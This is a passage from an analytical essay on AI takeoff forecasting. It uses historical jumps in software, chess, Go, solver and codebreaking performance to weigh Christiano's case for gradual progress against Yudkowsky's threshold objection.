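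Solvers and chess programs are also much narrower than modern AI, although an advance in a narrow program can help with other kinds of problems. A commenter on Grace's report recalled that researchers in automated planning once got a roughly tenfold speed-up by translating their problems into SAT. Specialised planning programs caught up within a year.

The strongest objection to treating AI as pure software is that training it requires chips, data centres and electricity. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson and colleagues attributed 49–94% of the improvement in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration to computing power. Like the 88% for chess, these shares are better read as upper limits, but they suggest that AI belongs somewhere between software and heavy industry.

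Progress that depends on physical infrastructure is usually slower and smoother, since data centres take time to build. But it can also jump when spending rises suddenly. For example, the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and AlphaGo used far more hardware than earlier Go programs.

### Christiano's case for gradual progress

Christiano chose chess for his proposed experiment because of its long, consistent record, though he accepted that other domains were more relevant to future AI. A critic in the discussion below *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* objected that on other problems a single paper had reduced the computation needed by 20 orders of magnitude. The critic suggested placing problems on a scale from almost purely software-driven to almost purely hardware-driven progress, and asked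 why AI should be near chess.

Christiano agreed that there was a spectrum and placed chess, SAT, factoring and image classification close together on it, far from multiplication. He expected AI that helps with research to resemble that group. He knew of very few enormous one-step gains on "problems that anyone cared about", because people had found such breakthroughs "before they mattered, not after". The critic had also complained that chess programs improved through many small tricks, and Christiano replied that machine learning did too.

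A problem's place on the scale can depend on the level of performance considered. Later graphs from Hippke suggest that modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about one fiftieth of the winner's computing power. Modern hardware would have reduced the cost of the same win more than a thousandfold. At the 2015 level of play, software looks much more important, because old programs can hardly reach that level on any computer.

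In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that progress is likely to be gradual because valuable technology usually takes a lot of work, and because the prospect of large rewards attracts people who find the easy improvements early. By this reasoning, jumps are most likely in areas where few people have tried to make progress. He thought DeepMind's Go programs had ended up perhaps ten years ahead of trend because little effort had gone into Go before.

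### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky doubted that bridge lengths or ship sizes had anything to do with AI. He thought people at the time could not have predicted from trends in transport that the Wright brothers' aircraft would fly when earlier machines had not. The forerunners that historians can always find afterwards may have had almost none of the new machine's effect.

Yudkowsky used a nuclear chain reaction as an example of a small change having a large effect. If each fission causes an average of 0.999 further fissions, the reaction dies out, while at 1.001 it keeps growing, even though the two reactors are almost identical in design. He also pointed out that chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but have had far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. AI might similarly become far more powerful after a small change in method.

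Such thresholds exist, but ship sizes and solver speeds can't show whether AI is close to one. Rob Bensinger, who also took part, said that relying on the general record of technology was like worrying in a bookshop that most shops don't sell books. Forecasters who know what kind of technology they are dealing with should study it directly.

Christiano had answered a similar objection in the chess discussion. He expected someone who learned about many fields that only partly resemble AI to forecast better than someone who dismissed each as too different. This is a good reply to a critic who has no other evidence, but a weaker one to someone with a specific reason to expect a threshold in AI. Christiano thought, however, that Yudkowsky's reasons led to few predictions that anyone could check in advance, and the two struggled to find near-term trends on which they clearly disagreed.

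### The strongest counterexamples

The gain of 20 orders of magnitude, which was probably in methods for checking a computer's calculations, fits Christiano's claim. Nobody could have relied on a method that needed 10²⁰ times as much work, so the breakthrough came before the problem mattered in practice. Rainbow, SIKE and HAWK also fit fairly well, because attackers broke or weakened them while they were still candidates for wide use.

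Popular programs can contain enormous inefficiencies, as *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* illustrates. A widely used machine learning library once had a routine that matched French words with English ones by searching 100,000 pairs of sentences for each of 900 million possible word pairs. Rewriting it to look only at words that appeared in the same pair of sentences reduced the work from 90 trillion operations to 10 million. Facebook had published a method for estimating how close two friends are, and a similar change made it about 250,000 times faster for someone with 500 friends.

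Many people used this code, but apparently few had tried to make it faster. The improvements came from ordinary good programming. Christiano's claim is therefore more accurate if "cared about" means people had worked hard on the specific thing being measured. The essay contrasts these gains with the 44-fold improvement in image recognition, which required no single revolutionary change.

MIP solvers pass this stricter test, since companies had been paying for faster ones for decades before cutting planes made a single release almost ten times faster than the one before. That gain is still far smaller than 20 orders of magnitude. AlphaGo is harder to classify, because programmers had worked on Go for thirty years, but their projects had far fewer people and much less hardware than DeepMind's. If a forecaster decides only after a jump that earlier effort was too small, no jump can count against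 the claim.

MD5 is the clearest counterexample. It was widely used across the internet when Wang's team made collisions about 33 million times easier to find. Christiano could reply that few people had spent years attacking it and that experts had already recommended replacing it. Even so, the practical break came after the problem mattered. Valsorda suspects that the undisclosed weakness of 2026 makes 256-bit elliptic curves much easier to break. If so, it would be an even stronger counterexample, because mathematicians have had four decades to study these curves.

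### How the choice of cases changes the answer

The software record gives very different impressions depending on which cases a forecaster includes.

| Cases | Largest jumps (years) | What a forecaster might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| LP, MIP, SAT and factoring benchmarks | 3–8 | progress is uneven but rarely far ahead of trend |
| Chess and Go | 4 in chess, 6–13 in Go | a well-funded newcomer can jump ahead |
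| Codebreaking | 22 to about 170, at the hardware rate | very large jumps happen, especially against new schemes |
| Machine learning | about 1–8 | no jump has clearly passed ten years, but the data are poor |

Some of these conclusions depend on very few cases. Without AlphaGo, the games contain no ten-year jump. Codebreaking looks much steadier if a forecaster includes only RSA, DES and AES, none of which has suddenly collapsed. Machine learning, which seems the obvious choice for predicting AI, has the shortest record. Grace similarly noted that only two trends in AI Impacts' sample concerned AI, too few to tell whether AI differs from other technology.

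Earlier effort explains the size of the jumps better than subject does. Developers had worked hard on chess programs and MIP solvers for decades, and their largest jumps were equivalent to eight years of progress or less. Larger jumps mostly came where few people had tried or the target was new, with MD5 as the main exception.

This is hard to apply to AI. Companies spend enormous sums on improving AI in general, but perhaps almost nothing on a particular ability until someone decides to pursue it. A forecaster would need to know how many people and how much computing power had already gone into that ability, and Grace had very little such data even for chess and SAT.
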